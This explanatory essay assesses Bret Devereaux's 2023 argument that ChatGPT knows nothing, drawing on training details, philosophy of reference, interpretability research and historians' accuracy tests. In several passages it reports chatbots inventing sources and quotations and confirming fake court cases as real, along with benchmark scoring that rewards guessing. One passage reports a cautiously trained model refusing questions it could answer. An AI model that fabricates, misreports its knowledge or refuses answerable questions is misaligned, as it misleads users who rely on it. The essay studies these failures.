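# Bret Devereaux's 2023 essay "On ChatGPT" and its argument that chatbots know nothing

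## What did the essay say ChatGPT is, and how did it say it works?

The historian Bret Devereaux published "Collections: On ChatGPT" on his blog, A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry (ACOUP), on 17 February 2023. The essay is about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022. Devereaux argued that ChatGPT could not write an essay at all, because it models how words appear together and knows no facts, and so produces fluent text with no thought in it. He was disagreeing with a fair number of commentators who had concluded that winter that the college essay was finished, since ChatGPT could produce passable prose on almost any topic within seconds.

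Devereaux is an ancient and military historian who works mainly on the Roman economy and army. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he received his doctorate from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2018, with a dissertation on the material and social costs of Roman warfare in the third and second centuries BCE. He teaches at North Carolina State University, according to ACOUP's *About the Pedant*. He also writes for the general public on the blog and Twitter.

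The essay grew out of an argument on Twitter, where Devereaux had mentioned the week before that he was already receiving assignments produced with ChatGPT. Many people replied that the technology was the future, that it would disrupt his classroom, and that he had better get on board. The essay was his long answer. Because American privacy law protects students' papers, he used responses he had generated with ChatGPT himself to see what this sort of cheating would look like and how a teacher might catch it.

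Devereaux divides the essay into four parts. Under the heading "The Heck is a ChatGPT?", he explains what the program is and is not. He then asks what an essay is, and what a teaching essay is for. Teachers set these essays to give students practice in thinking and arguing, not because anyone needs the text. He concludes with the predicted disruption. The later parts depend on the first because, if the program has no thoughts, it cannot supply what Devereaux believes readers want from an essay, and a student who hands the work over to it gets no practice.

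Devereaux calls himself "a fully qualified end user" of language models and doesn't claim to understand the computer science. He adds that even the makers of such programs sometimes cannot tell how a program reached a particular result. He thinks an outsider can still judge a program's behaviour, because its limits show up whenever somebody uses it. He discusses only ChatGPT "in its current form" and declines to say what machine learning may be able to do later. He grants that some machine-learning products were already doing good work and that later ones, including language models, may do more.

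### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next piece. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Devereaux describes two stages in the making of ChatGPT. OpenAI first built a language model from a huge body of text, reportedly some 570 gigabytes, apparently none of it later than 2021. He could not find that the company had disclosed what the text included. People then refined the model by giving it prompts with suitable answers, or by having it generate several answers to one prompt and ranking them. Each round brought the output closer to what the trainers wanted. He emphasizes this human labour because enthusiasts often suggested that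 anyone could easily retrain ChatGPT on a large new set of texts.

That outline is sound, but some of the details need correcting. The figure of 570 gigabytes belongs to an older model, GPT-3. OpenAI's paper on that model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives it as the size of only one part of the training data, a crawl of the public web that had been filtered down from 45 terabytes. Two collections of books, the English Wikipedia and a set of pages gathered by following links supplied about 40 per cent of the text that GPT-3 saw in training. The figure was later repeated as the size of the whole, for instance in BBC Science Focus' guide *ChatGPT*. OpenAI published no such breakdown for the model under ChatGPT, so Devereaux was right to write "reportedly". That model's training data included computer code as well as prose, all of it from before the last quarter of 2021, as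 AIwire (2022) reported.

The other correction concerns the ranked answers. Devereaux treats the sorting itself as "the reward model", but the reward model is a second program, and the step that uses it is missing from his account. OpenAI (2022), in the post that launched ChatGPT, explained that it had used the methods of an earlier system, InstructGPT. For that system Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure:

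1. A team of 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these examples, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. With rankings for some 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained the reward model, which takes an answer and predicts how much a person would like it.
3. The language model answered some 31,000 prompts with no person looking on. The reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model so that its scores went up. This is reinforcement learning.

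In the last step, a program's estimate of human preference guides the tuning, and people influence it only through the rankings they gave earlier. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had its trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI did the ranking and tuning several times.

Devereaux complains of the length limit in the free version of ChatGPT, which in February 2023 ran on a model of the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list an update to the free model on 13 February, four days before the essay came out. At the beginning of March, the company began selling developers access to gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". The free version of mid-February probably ran on this model or a close relative. GPT-4 followed on 14 March,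 for paying subscribers only. OpenAI first announced web browsing for ChatGPT on 23 March, so the program Devereaux tested could not look anything up.

### The argument from word statistics

Before discussing ChatGPT itself, Devereaux describes people's tendency to see minds in things. They credit their pets with more understanding than pets have, and they have treated winds and waves as gods and pleaded with them. He argues that chatbots are built to take advantage of this tendency. Because the program replies as a person would, users assume there is a mind behind the replies when there is none. He calls this the key to understanding what ChatGPT is and what it can do.

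His case for saying so can stand as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training gives the model information of one sort only, about how words appear in relation to each other: how often they occur together, how closely, in what positions.
2. Words are symbols. Each stands for something in the world, its referent, and whether a statement is true depends on how things stand with the referents.
3. The model has no access to referents. It has the words alone, with no definitions and no separate facts to consult.
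4. Therefore it knows nothing about the topics on which people ask it to write, and it cannot tell a true statement from a false one.

Devereaux supports his first premise by comparing ChatGPT's training to reading a library. He says ChatGPT read every book there once, distilled the statistical relationships between the words, and burned the library down. It therefore can't research a question as many people assume it does, perhaps by checking Wikipedia. The "once" is wrong for GPT-3, the nearest model with published figures. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its training went over Wikipedia about 3.4 times and covered less than half of the filtered web crawl.

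The image of the fire is closer to the truth. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model keeps no copies of the text it learned from. It can still reproduce some of that text, since large models have "the capacity to memorize vast amounts of content", according to the GPT-3 paper. The numbers are not a table of how often one word stands near another, though Devereaux's wording can leave that impression, and critics of his argument focus on what the numbers do encode.

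Devereaux uses water to illustrate the gap between words and the things they refer to. ChatGPT, he argues, does not know that water makes you wet. It has picked up that "water" and "wet" tend to appear together and that people sometimes write "water makes you wet", for reasons it cannot understand. Similarly, it can answer that the First World War started in 1914 because "World War I", "start" and "1914" appear together in its training data. Devereaux does not count this correct answer as knowledge, because the same process can produce a wrong or nonsensical answer with exactly the same confidence.

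In one place, Devereaux writes that ChatGPT does know that those words tend to appear together, but he denies that it knows anything about the war. The thesis he settles on, which he introduces with "more correctly," is that the program cannot know anything about the topics it writes on. That is narrower than his most sweeping sentences, such as the one that calls ChatGPT incapable of knowing anything at all.

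Devereaux also considers the objection that if ChatGPT links "1914" to the start of the war, it may in some sense know the date, since human memory also works by association. He replies first that people assess how reliable their associations are. They may see at once that an answer that came to mind can't be right, or notice that they don't know and look it up. Second, people can check words against the things they name. The words "wool blanket" remind people of the look, feel or smell of actual blankets, as well as related words. ChatGPT has only the related words, so it can't distinguish books that exist from books that don't and, he says, will describe either.

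These replies also supply a premise that the numbered steps leave unstated, which is that knowledge requires contact with the things words refer to, or at least some way of checking. Without that premise, ChatGPT's lack of contact wouldn't rule out knowledge. Devereaux takes the premise from how human minds work and doesn't argue for it separately.

Devereaux says that when someone asks ChatGPT for an essay, it picks out words likely to go with the prompt and puts them in the order they most often appear in, as adjusted by training on human feedback. It does not consider the topic, look up references, settle on an answer or gather evidence for it. The spelling and grammar come out flawless, but nothing in the process, as he describes it, ensures that the sentences follow logically from one another.

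Devereaux describes ChatGPT's output using a comparison from the writer Ted Chiang, whose article "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" had appeared in *The New Yorker* about a week earlier. A JPEG is an image file made small by "lossy" compression, which keeps the gist of the original but permanently discards some of the detail. Chiang compared ChatGPT to a lossy compression of an enormous amount of text, with smooth, grammatical filler in place of the lost detail, as Willison (2023) summarized it at the time in *9th February 2023*. The comparison had critics from the start, including the blogger Domenic, who called it wrong and misleading, but Devereaux relies on it through the rest of the essay. He calls the output a "very lossy" reproduction of the training data, meaning an unfaithful one, and says it contains nothing new. In his view, when ChatGPT seems to report research, it is giving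 a degraded copy of research that somebody else did.

### Why he rejects the word "hallucination"

"Hallucination" is the usual name for false statements of fact in a language model's output. Devereaux objects that the word begs the question, in the old sense of building the conclusion you have to prove into your opening terms. His example is a lawyer who calls the defendant "the criminal" during the trial. A hallucination is a distortion of sense perception, so only something with a mind can have one. Saying that ChatGPT hallucinates therefore assumes that it has a mind before the discussion starts. The term reflects the same tendency that leads people to anthropomorphize pets and the weather.

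The word also implies a malfunction, and Devereaux sees none. If a user asks for a source, ChatGPT may supply the title and author of a book that does not exist. It has put together the kind of words that appear in citations in a statistically probable way, which is all it ever does, and it would produce a real reference by the same process. Devereaux therefore considers an invented source an undesired output from a program "functioning perfectly". He compares ChatGPT to the software on a phone that guesses the next word of a message, though far more sophisticated. He even writes that ChatGPT absorbed its training materials "with perfect accuracy", which seems to conflict with the idea of a lossy copy.

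OpenAI's own researchers described the mechanism in similar terms but drew a different conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and they attributed made-up facts to that mismatch. An invented book satisfies the original training objective even though it fails the user. The researchers treated such inventions as unintended behaviour to be reduced, and they measured a "hallucination rate". On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, GPT-3 added other information in 41 per cent of cases and InstructGPT in 21 per cent.

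Human feedback did not stop ChatGPT from giving false answers. In the post that launched it, OpenAI warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and said that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly. Example answers written by people could also mislead the model, because the best answer depends on what the model has learned, and the trainers wrote from their own knowledge.

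Devereaux thinks it premature to assume that the problem will go away. He says flatly that ChatGPT, as it stood, was not built to analyze or verify anything. He is less firm about its successors. He argues that more of the same kind of training would not add those abilities, any more than making better can-openers leads to a mobile phone, and that an end to invented facts would "probably" take an entirely new sort of machine. He leaves open whether anyone can build one, though he suspects it is possible.

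## Does predicting words rule out knowing anything?

Most of Devereaux's conclusions depend on inferring what ChatGPT can know from how OpenAI trained it. He defends this inference by saying that people, unlike ChatGPT, check how reliable their associations are and connect their words to the things they refer to. Researchers can test the claim about reliability with experiments, but the claim about connecting words to things is part of a philosophical debate much older than ChatGPT.

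### Can words reach things the speaker has never met?

Devereaux illustrates the tie between words and things with a wool blanket, which nearly everybody has touched, but nobody alive has met a Carthaginian. One ACOUP reader compared ChatGPT to a person born blind who learns facts about colours, and added that everybody is in much the same position towards atoms, black holes and ancient Romans. Devereaux could reply that a historian of Rome has at least been hungry and handled metal, and brings that experience to the texts. That is a reasonable reply, but it implies that people can gain knowledge through words of things they have never encountered, provided that some of the words are tied to things.

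In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argued that a word can refer to something its user has never experienced. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence to someone. Luke got it from a one-sentence article, which is all he has ever read about Peano. Gödel actually proved the theorem, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke's beliefs can't explain this difference, since his only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it by the history of the word, which Luke picked up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

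Externalism about reference, a view developed mainly by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, holds that what a word refers to depends on its history of use among speakers rather than on each speaker's own experience. In one of Putnam's cases, a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech still means beeches by "beech", because the speaker defers to people who can. Language models are trained on words with such histories. Devereaux wrote that ChatGPT has words "stripped entirely of their referents", but if the externalists are right, a lack of experience doesn't remove the referents.

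Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to a speech community, and whether it would need some slight intention to use words as the community does. But referring to something takes little knowledge of it. Luke refers to Peano and knows next to nothing about him, so a model's words could refer even if everything it asserted was wrong.

The best-known scholarly argument on Devereaux's side predates ChatGPT. "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, imagines two English speakers stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict how one speaker answers the other. One day it cuts the cable and replies in that person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult,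 it responds convincingly with praise. But when the islander reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't offer anything useful, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which normally involves something outside language. They conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen don't contradict this outright. They point out that they ask only whether a program's words refer to things, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether the program can learn how words relate to things. The octopus's "bear" might refer to bears even if the octopus is clueless about them.

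The bear example is no longer a good test. Current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks because people have written a good deal about both, whereas the octopus had only two islanders' conversations to learn from. Bender and Koller can still hold that the model attaches no meaning to its advice, because their definition of meaning doesn't depend on how good the advice is. But that argument doesn't help Devereaux much, since he wanted to explain why ChatGPT's answers were bad.

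The two sides also assume different theories of mind. One reader complained that Devereaux had adopted a strong form of the Chinese Room argument without discussing it. In that argument, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese correctly by following a rulebook for symbols he can't read, without understanding any Chinese. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system, so the man and the rulebook together might understand Chinese even though the man alone doesn't. Devereaux's most sweeping claim, that ChatGPT is incapable of knowing anything at all, depends on something like Searle's view. Another reader defended him by arguing that he had denied understanding only to the simple associations in ChatGPT and left room for richer ones. This milder reading fits his hedges better, and it makes the dispute one about how simple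 ChatGPT's associations are.

### What prediction can teach a program

Several readers thought Devereaux had badly underrated chatbots. They argued that predicting the next word is the program's task, not a description of how the program does it. One asked at what point the most efficient way to predict text becomes a model of the things the text describes.

Grunewald (2023) developed the same thought in *Against LLM Reductionism*, less than three weeks after Devereaux's essay, arguing against Gary Marcus, Ted Chiang and Emily Bender. He imagined a hundred thousand chimpanzees in sensory deprivation chambers who must guess the next word of texts from the internet. Only the best 1 per cent breed, and this goes on for a trillion years. Early mutations favour guessing "the" a lot. Later ones favour completing "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and still later ones produce habits that work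 just like inference. Selection here is only for prediction, but it may produce something far more capable than a guesser of common words. Kelly makes the general point in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that "pattern matching" describes the pressure that training puts on a system but not the system that results.

Grunewald also had experiments to point to. In one, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the GPT type on records of games of Othello. The network received only lists of moves, never a board, but the researchers found that its internal numbers represented the positions of the pieces. When they altered that representation, the moves it predicted changed accordingly. In another, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network on addition that wraps round to zero at 113, as hours do at twelve. The network first memorized the examples, then, after much more training, learned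 a general method that treats numbers as rotations around a circle.

The Othello result shows that Devereaux's inference is invalid, because a program can learn solely from how symbols follow one another and still form a usable model of what they represent. It doesn't show that ChatGPT had such a model of Roman history, which is very different from a closed game on 64 squares. Grunewald was careful on this point. He described an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then described the tower as being across from St Peter's. He had taken this as strong evidence of human-like concepts until he read that the edit worked in only one direction. When asked about the famous tower in Rome, the model did not seem to identify it as the Eiffel Tower.

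Devereaux's defenders pointed to ChatGPT's mistakes. One reader had asked it to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, and it gave the standard proof. When the reader then asked it to prove that the number is rational, it apologized for its earlier answer, repeated the same proof and again concluded that the number is irrational. Another reader argued that a person stops making up citations after one rebuke at most, while ChatGPT must have received a great many in training and still made them up, so it probably had no concept of a real citation. That is a good argument from behaviour, and answering it requires evidence from inside the models.

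### What researchers have found inside

Interpretability research looks inside a trained model to find out how it computes its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released in October 2024. Because single neurons in such a model tend to have several unrelated functions, the researchers built a substitute model that was easier to interpret, with 30 million "features", units that often correspond to one recognizable concept each. They traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, then checked the result by suppressing or activating the features in the real model.

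Researchers gave a language model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They traced the answer from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced Texas with California, it answered "Sacramento". Devereaux had written that ChatGPT could reproduce a conclusion only if some text in its training data had already stated it explicitly. Here a model combined two facts, and changing the intermediate one changed the answer to match. The model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

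In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, the researchers also found features for a rhyme word before the model began the line ending in that word. This is hard to reconcile with Devereaux's comparison of ChatGPT to a phone keyboard.

The same study bears on his claim that only people assess how reliable their associations are. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model declines to answer factual questions by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress this refusal. Sometimes they suppress it when the model has little information beyond the name, and the model then gives a false answer. For instance, it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he had no part in. So the model has a crude version of the check Devereaux thought was missing.

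Later work has found that models store facts in a more orderly way than Devereaux's phrase for ChatGPT, "no discrete facts", suggests. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes how, in the ideal case, a model combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature for the man, and that feature's connections then supply facts about him. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in the open model Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one person or place. When the researchers suppressed them, the model lost its facts about that subject, and activating a single neuron was often enough to steer the model towards those facts. They found candidates for such neurons in seven models from five families.

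None of this concerns the ChatGPT of February 2023, whose internals outsiders could not examine. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying trace for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, with no claim about how common it is. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a philosophical worry about the labels, arguing that reading everyday mental categories off a model's internals is too fragile unless researchers also test how the model behaves across many settings. A feature for Texas that functions as a belief about Texas may be a belief, or it may only be useful to describe it as one. That distinction matters far more to followers of Searle than to functionalists, who see little difference between the two.

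### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at OpenAI, gives a good answer to the reader who asked why ChatGPT never learned to stop inventing citations. In the paper's opening examples, the team asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Three popular chatbots, working without web search, each gave a wrong title for his dissertation.

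Part of the cause lies in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the easier job of sorting given statements into valid ones and errors. A model that can't sort can't write reliably either, and they prove a relation between the two error rates:

writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the data, which is usually not far after this stage. Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. A model with nothing to go on spreads its probability evenly over the dates, which makes δ zero and its sorting no better than a coin toss, an error rate of one half. The formula then puts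 at least 99.7 per cent of the birthdays it states in the wrong, which is what random guessing among 365 dates would give. Facts that appear only once are nearly as bad. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

This counts against Devereaux's own example. The outbreak of the First World War in 1914 appears in countless documents, so a model that gives the date isn't right by luck. Many philosophers count a true belief as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. By that standard, ChatGPT arguably knew when the war began, if it had beliefs at all, but did not know Kalai's birthday. Devereaux inferred from confident errors on some questions that the correct answers on others weren't knowledge, but the same reasoning would rule out knowledge from human memory, since people also misremember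 things confidently.

The theory also helps with a conflict in Devereaux's essay, which says that ChatGPT absorbed its training data with "perfect accuracy" but also describes a lossy copy. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that only repeated error-free texts would make no errors, so perfect absorption can't explain the invented books. Devereaux's argument depends on the lossy copy. "Perfect accuracy" makes sense only as a claim that nothing malfunctioned, and Kalai and colleagues largely agree with that claim, since in their theory ordinary training produces such errors. They keep the word "hallucination" but grant that it "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

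The way this line of work defines a fact gives Devereaux's argument some support. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines truth only by the documents a model is trained on. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it can produce statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The framework doesn't address whether the documents themselves are accurate.

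Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests work against this, because most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model that guesses when unsure ranks above an equally able one that admits ignorance. For example, on ten questions where a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing right, it can expect two points if it guesses every time and none if it always answers "I don't know". If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guesses would be expected to gain two points and lose eight, for a total of minus six, which is worse than the zero for admitting ignorance.

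So a program that keeps making things up may still have some way to tell what it knows. It may be getting rewarded for answering whether it knows or not. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are scored, which wouldn't require a new kind of machine. But a model that declines to answer more often only makes up less; it doesn't know any more than before.

### The can-opener and the alchemist

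Devereaux thought that analysis and verification would probably take an entirely new machine, just as improving a can-opener will never turn it into a phone. Near the end of the essay, he compared AI engineers to alchemists, who could judge gold only by its outward qualities. The alchemists didn't know that gold is an element, or that no chemical reaction can remove three protons from an atom of lead. They discovered a good deal of chemistry but never made gold. He argued that AI engineers likewise build ever more convincing imitations of a mind without knowing what a mind is, hoping that a perfect imitation will turn out to be the real thing. He could easily imagine this working, but he thought it might equally be a dead end.

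The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 RAND Corporation report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". A reader commenting on Devereaux's post mentioned Dreyfus and a joke he credited to his brother Stuart, about claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon. Dreyfus was attacking programs that worked by explicit rules, and he believed that human intelligence depends on having a body and growing up in the world. The rule-based programs did stall, which supports the comparison in their case, but language models came out of a different line of research.

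Another reader replied that gold has an exact definition, 79 protons, but "mind" has none, so something with every property people associate with minds may not be missing anything. The reader cited Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment in support, but it supports the opposite conclusion. Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves just like water, and Putnam concluded that it isn't water because its chemical composition is different. The answer depends on whether "mind" works like "water" and "gold", which name a hidden nature, or like "hat", the reader's own example, which names anything that serves the purpose.

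That question matters less to the forecast about machines than it seems, because analysis and verification are tasks. A program that looks up a cited book and finds that it doesn't exist has checked the citation, whatever the program's inner nature. The can-opener is therefore the comparison to test, and by 2026 it can be tested, since language models now check sources and work through problems in history and mathematics that were far beyond ChatGPT.

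These systems are still built around a language model that produces one piece of a word after another. They produce the long reasoning before an answer in the same way, and search is an addition to the model. The biggest change is in the training. Developers now have models attempt many problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming, and reward them for being right. Reinforcement learning for the ChatGPT that Devereaux wrote about mostly rewarded answers that people were likely to prefer.

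A defender of Devereaux can fairly say that these additions supply what he found missing. Search gives the system access to sources outside its training data, and checkable answers give it a standard other than plausible wording. He had written that the abilities lay outside both the structure of ChatGPT and what its training procedures would train. He was largely right about training, since developers did have to reward something new, but he was wrong, or at least far too pessimistic, about structure. Developers did not have to discard the language model, and his forecast holds only if a language model with a search tool and a different reward counts as "an entirely new sort of machine", which stretches the phrase a long way. Kalai and colleagues' analysis also covers models that reason and search, so the old reasons for guessing still apply to the new systems.

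## Can a chatbot write an essay, and what did Devereaux's tests show?

Devereaux defines an essay as a fairly short piece of writing that argues for something true about the world outside it, using evidence chosen to convince a reader. Video and photo essays also count, because they too make a claim and support it. He thinks even a Wikipedia article takes some analysis, since its writers have to decide which facts to trust, which to include and how to arrange them.

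He breaks the work into four steps:

1. The writer observes the subject.
2. The writer draws a conclusion about it.
3. The writer organizes the evidence so that the logical connections show.
4. The writer communicates the result to a reader, clearly and persuasively.

Devereaux says ChatGPT can do only the last step of writing an essay, and that a well-trained human writer is generally better at that too. He calls it incompetent at organizing evidence and incapable of observing or analyzing anything, though its output may look like analysis.

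Devereaux describes an essay as a box made of words that people use to hand their thoughts to someone else. He compares ChatGPT to a friendly but dim neighbour who notices how pleased you look when an Amazon parcel arrives, and so has empty Amazon boxes sent to your house, when what you wanted was the contents. He admits that some people do want empty boxes, such as content mills, which publish masses of vaguely relevant text to attract visitors from search engines. He also allows that ChatGPT might draft routine legal and corporate documents, but it can't catch its own mistakes, and a bad contract can cost a company millions.

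This comparison depends only on what the reader receives, so people can test it by examining the texts. Devereaux did so with both a question about two books and an essay on the Roman army.

### Two books on Roman strategy

In *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire*, Edward Luttwak argued that the emperors defended their frontiers according to a deliberate overall plan. Benjamin Isaac wrote *The Limits of Empire* as an explicit rebuttal, arguing that Rome had no grand strategy because the Romans couldn't conceive of strategy in that way.

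Devereaux asked ChatGPT how the two books are related. It described each one and concluded that they "intersect in some ways". Devereaux found the description of Isaac's book poor too, since it mostly missed the core argument. The historian David Potter opened his 1990 review of Isaac's book by calling it "a new and formidable challenge" to Luttwak, and Devereaux points out that this review was the first free result of a simple Google search.

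Devereaux treats this as a failure of reading comprehension. He reasons that ChatGPT must have had the answer in its training data, or it couldn't have described the books at all. But a program could learn to describe a book from a publisher's blurb that never mentions the quarrel. Other answers he had seen made Devereaux fairly sure that the data included the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, a free online journal, but he admitted he couldn't be certain. OpenAI might also have collected a page without training on it, as it did with much of GPT-3's web crawl.

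His follow-up questions make the problem worse. He thinks Everett Wheeler's two-part 1993 article demolished nearly all of Isaac's arguments. ChatGPT couldn't describe Wheeler's criticisms. When Devereaux asked for Isaac's most prominent critics, it left out Wheeler and named Adrian Goldsworthy, Jeremy Armstrong, John W.I. Lee and Christopher Mackay, none of whom is much involved in the debate. Devereaux supposes that nobody in the training data had discussed Wheeler's article. So he blames the bad answer about Wheeler on missing data and the bad answer about Luttwak on missing understanding, though he couldn't see the data in either case.

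The comparison with Google was also uneven. The person in Devereaux's example has Potter's review open on the screen, whereas ChatGPT at that time couldn't look anything up. He could have tested reading comprehension by pasting Potter's first paragraph into the prompt and asking the question. The test is a fair measure of ChatGPT as a research tool, since a student with this question would have done much better with a search engine, but it is weak evidence that the program couldn't have recognized a rebuttal.

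### An essay on the Roman army

For the other test, Devereaux asked ChatGPT for 8,000 words on "the causes of Roman military success in the third and second centuries BCE". He knew the free version couldn't write that much in one answer, but he wanted to see how the introduction would set up the parts it wouldn't reach. ChatGPT set up an essay in three or four chunks, the first only 224 words long, and he had to prompt it twice more to get to the end. He concluded that it couldn't plan a longer piece of writing.

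The facts were worse than the structure. Of the 38 factual claims Devereaux counted, 7 (18 per cent) were correct, 7 were badly distorted and 24 were wrong. He would not have passed the paper. Three or four such errors would normally be enough for him to call a student in to discuss research methods.

This was one essay from one early model, and Devereaux was the only marker. He says the exact count would vary with the person counting. The topic fell within the field of his dissertation, so he was very well qualified to mark the essay and probably severe. If the 38 claims were independent, the sample would put the program's true rate of correct claims on such a task between about 9 and 33 per cent. But one mistake in an essay tends to lead to others, so the real range is wider. The essay was still poor, but 18 per cent is not a general accuracy rate for ChatGPT, even on Roman history.

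Spencer McDaniel, then a graduate student in ancient history, ran a similar trial and published it the same week as *ChatGPT Is Impressive for a Bot, But Not for a Human* on the blog Tales of Times Forgotten. McDaniel hadn't yet seen Devereaux's essay. In the test most like Devereaux's, ChatGPT wrote a short essay on the Galli, eunuch priests of the goddess Cybele and the subject of McDaniel's undergraduate thesis. When McDaniel asked for citations, ChatGPT listed three online articles that didn't exist but resembled real ones. For example, the *Encyclopedia Britannica* has an article on Cybele, but under the title "Great Mother of the Gods".

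McDaniel called the essay's introduction mostly decent and one other paragraph more or less correct. But ChatGPT wrote that the Galli often castrated themselves in secret, without medical help, whereas many ancient writers describe a frenzied public spectacle. McDaniel guessed that the program had mixed in modern writing about self-castration. Like Devereaux, McDaniel would have given the essay a failing grade.

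ChatGPT did better with simple Greek sentences from a workbook, getting most of them mostly right, which was far better than Google Translate had managed in 2019. It had much more trouble with rare or surprising facts. When McDaniel asked which god kills the demon Azag in the Sumerian poem *Lugal-e*, it answered Enki instead of Ninurta. When McDaniel attributed a famous line by Thucydides to Herodotus, ChatGPT accepted the attribution and explained what Herodotus had meant. It also denied that Plutarch tells of Themistocles sacrificing three Persian prisoners before the battle of Salamis, although Plutarch does tell that story.

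Both trials support the main point that ChatGPT in February 2023 wrote fluent history with unreliable facts and sources. They share some weaknesses, though. Both historians tested the same product on subjects they knew unusually well, and neither repeated the questions enough to show how much the answers varied. One of McDaniel's readers asked in German who discovered America and was told Columbus, then asked about Erik the Red and was told that he had discovered it first. On another day, in English, the same reader got a good answer that covered both the Indigenous peoples and the Vikings.

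A larger test of a later model suggests that the two historians weren't just unlucky. Researchers connected with Seshat, a databank of world history, gave expert-level questions to GPT-4 Turbo. Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* reports that its balanced accuracy was 46 per cent. Balanced accuracy averages the scores for each kind of answer, so a program can't do well just by repeating the most common one.

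### Do chatbots still invent sources?

In May 2023, newspapers reported that a lawyer in a case against the airline Avianca had filed a brief written with ChatGPT, and that some of the court cases it cited did not exist. According to a reader of ACOUP, the lawyer had supposedly checked by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were.

Chatbots were still inventing the contents of sources in 2026. Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, assigns his students a paragraph from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old girl he calls Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online. After finding a strange misquotation in a student's paper, Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko had written about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1944 (Sand, 2026, *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*).

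Google's Gemini Pro answered that Setsuko had been a typist on Saipan and summarized her experience of the battle. She had been at school in the Japanese countryside and had never visited the island. Gemini also said her diary began "Now begins our cave life", a phrase Sand traced to an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary that is widely quoted online. ChatGPT made up direct quotations. When Sand asked Gemini and ChatGPT for sources, they made up more. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no public record of such a diary.

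This is close to what Devereaux described. The programs had no access to the diary, so they put together a typical one from other people's writing about the battle. Sand suspects that invention is fundamental to these systems' design, but DeepSeek is also a language model, and it responded that it didn't know. That fits better with the view that models guess because their training rewards guessing. Sand is reluctant to generalize from such a quick test, and three answers to one question can't show how often any of these products invents things.

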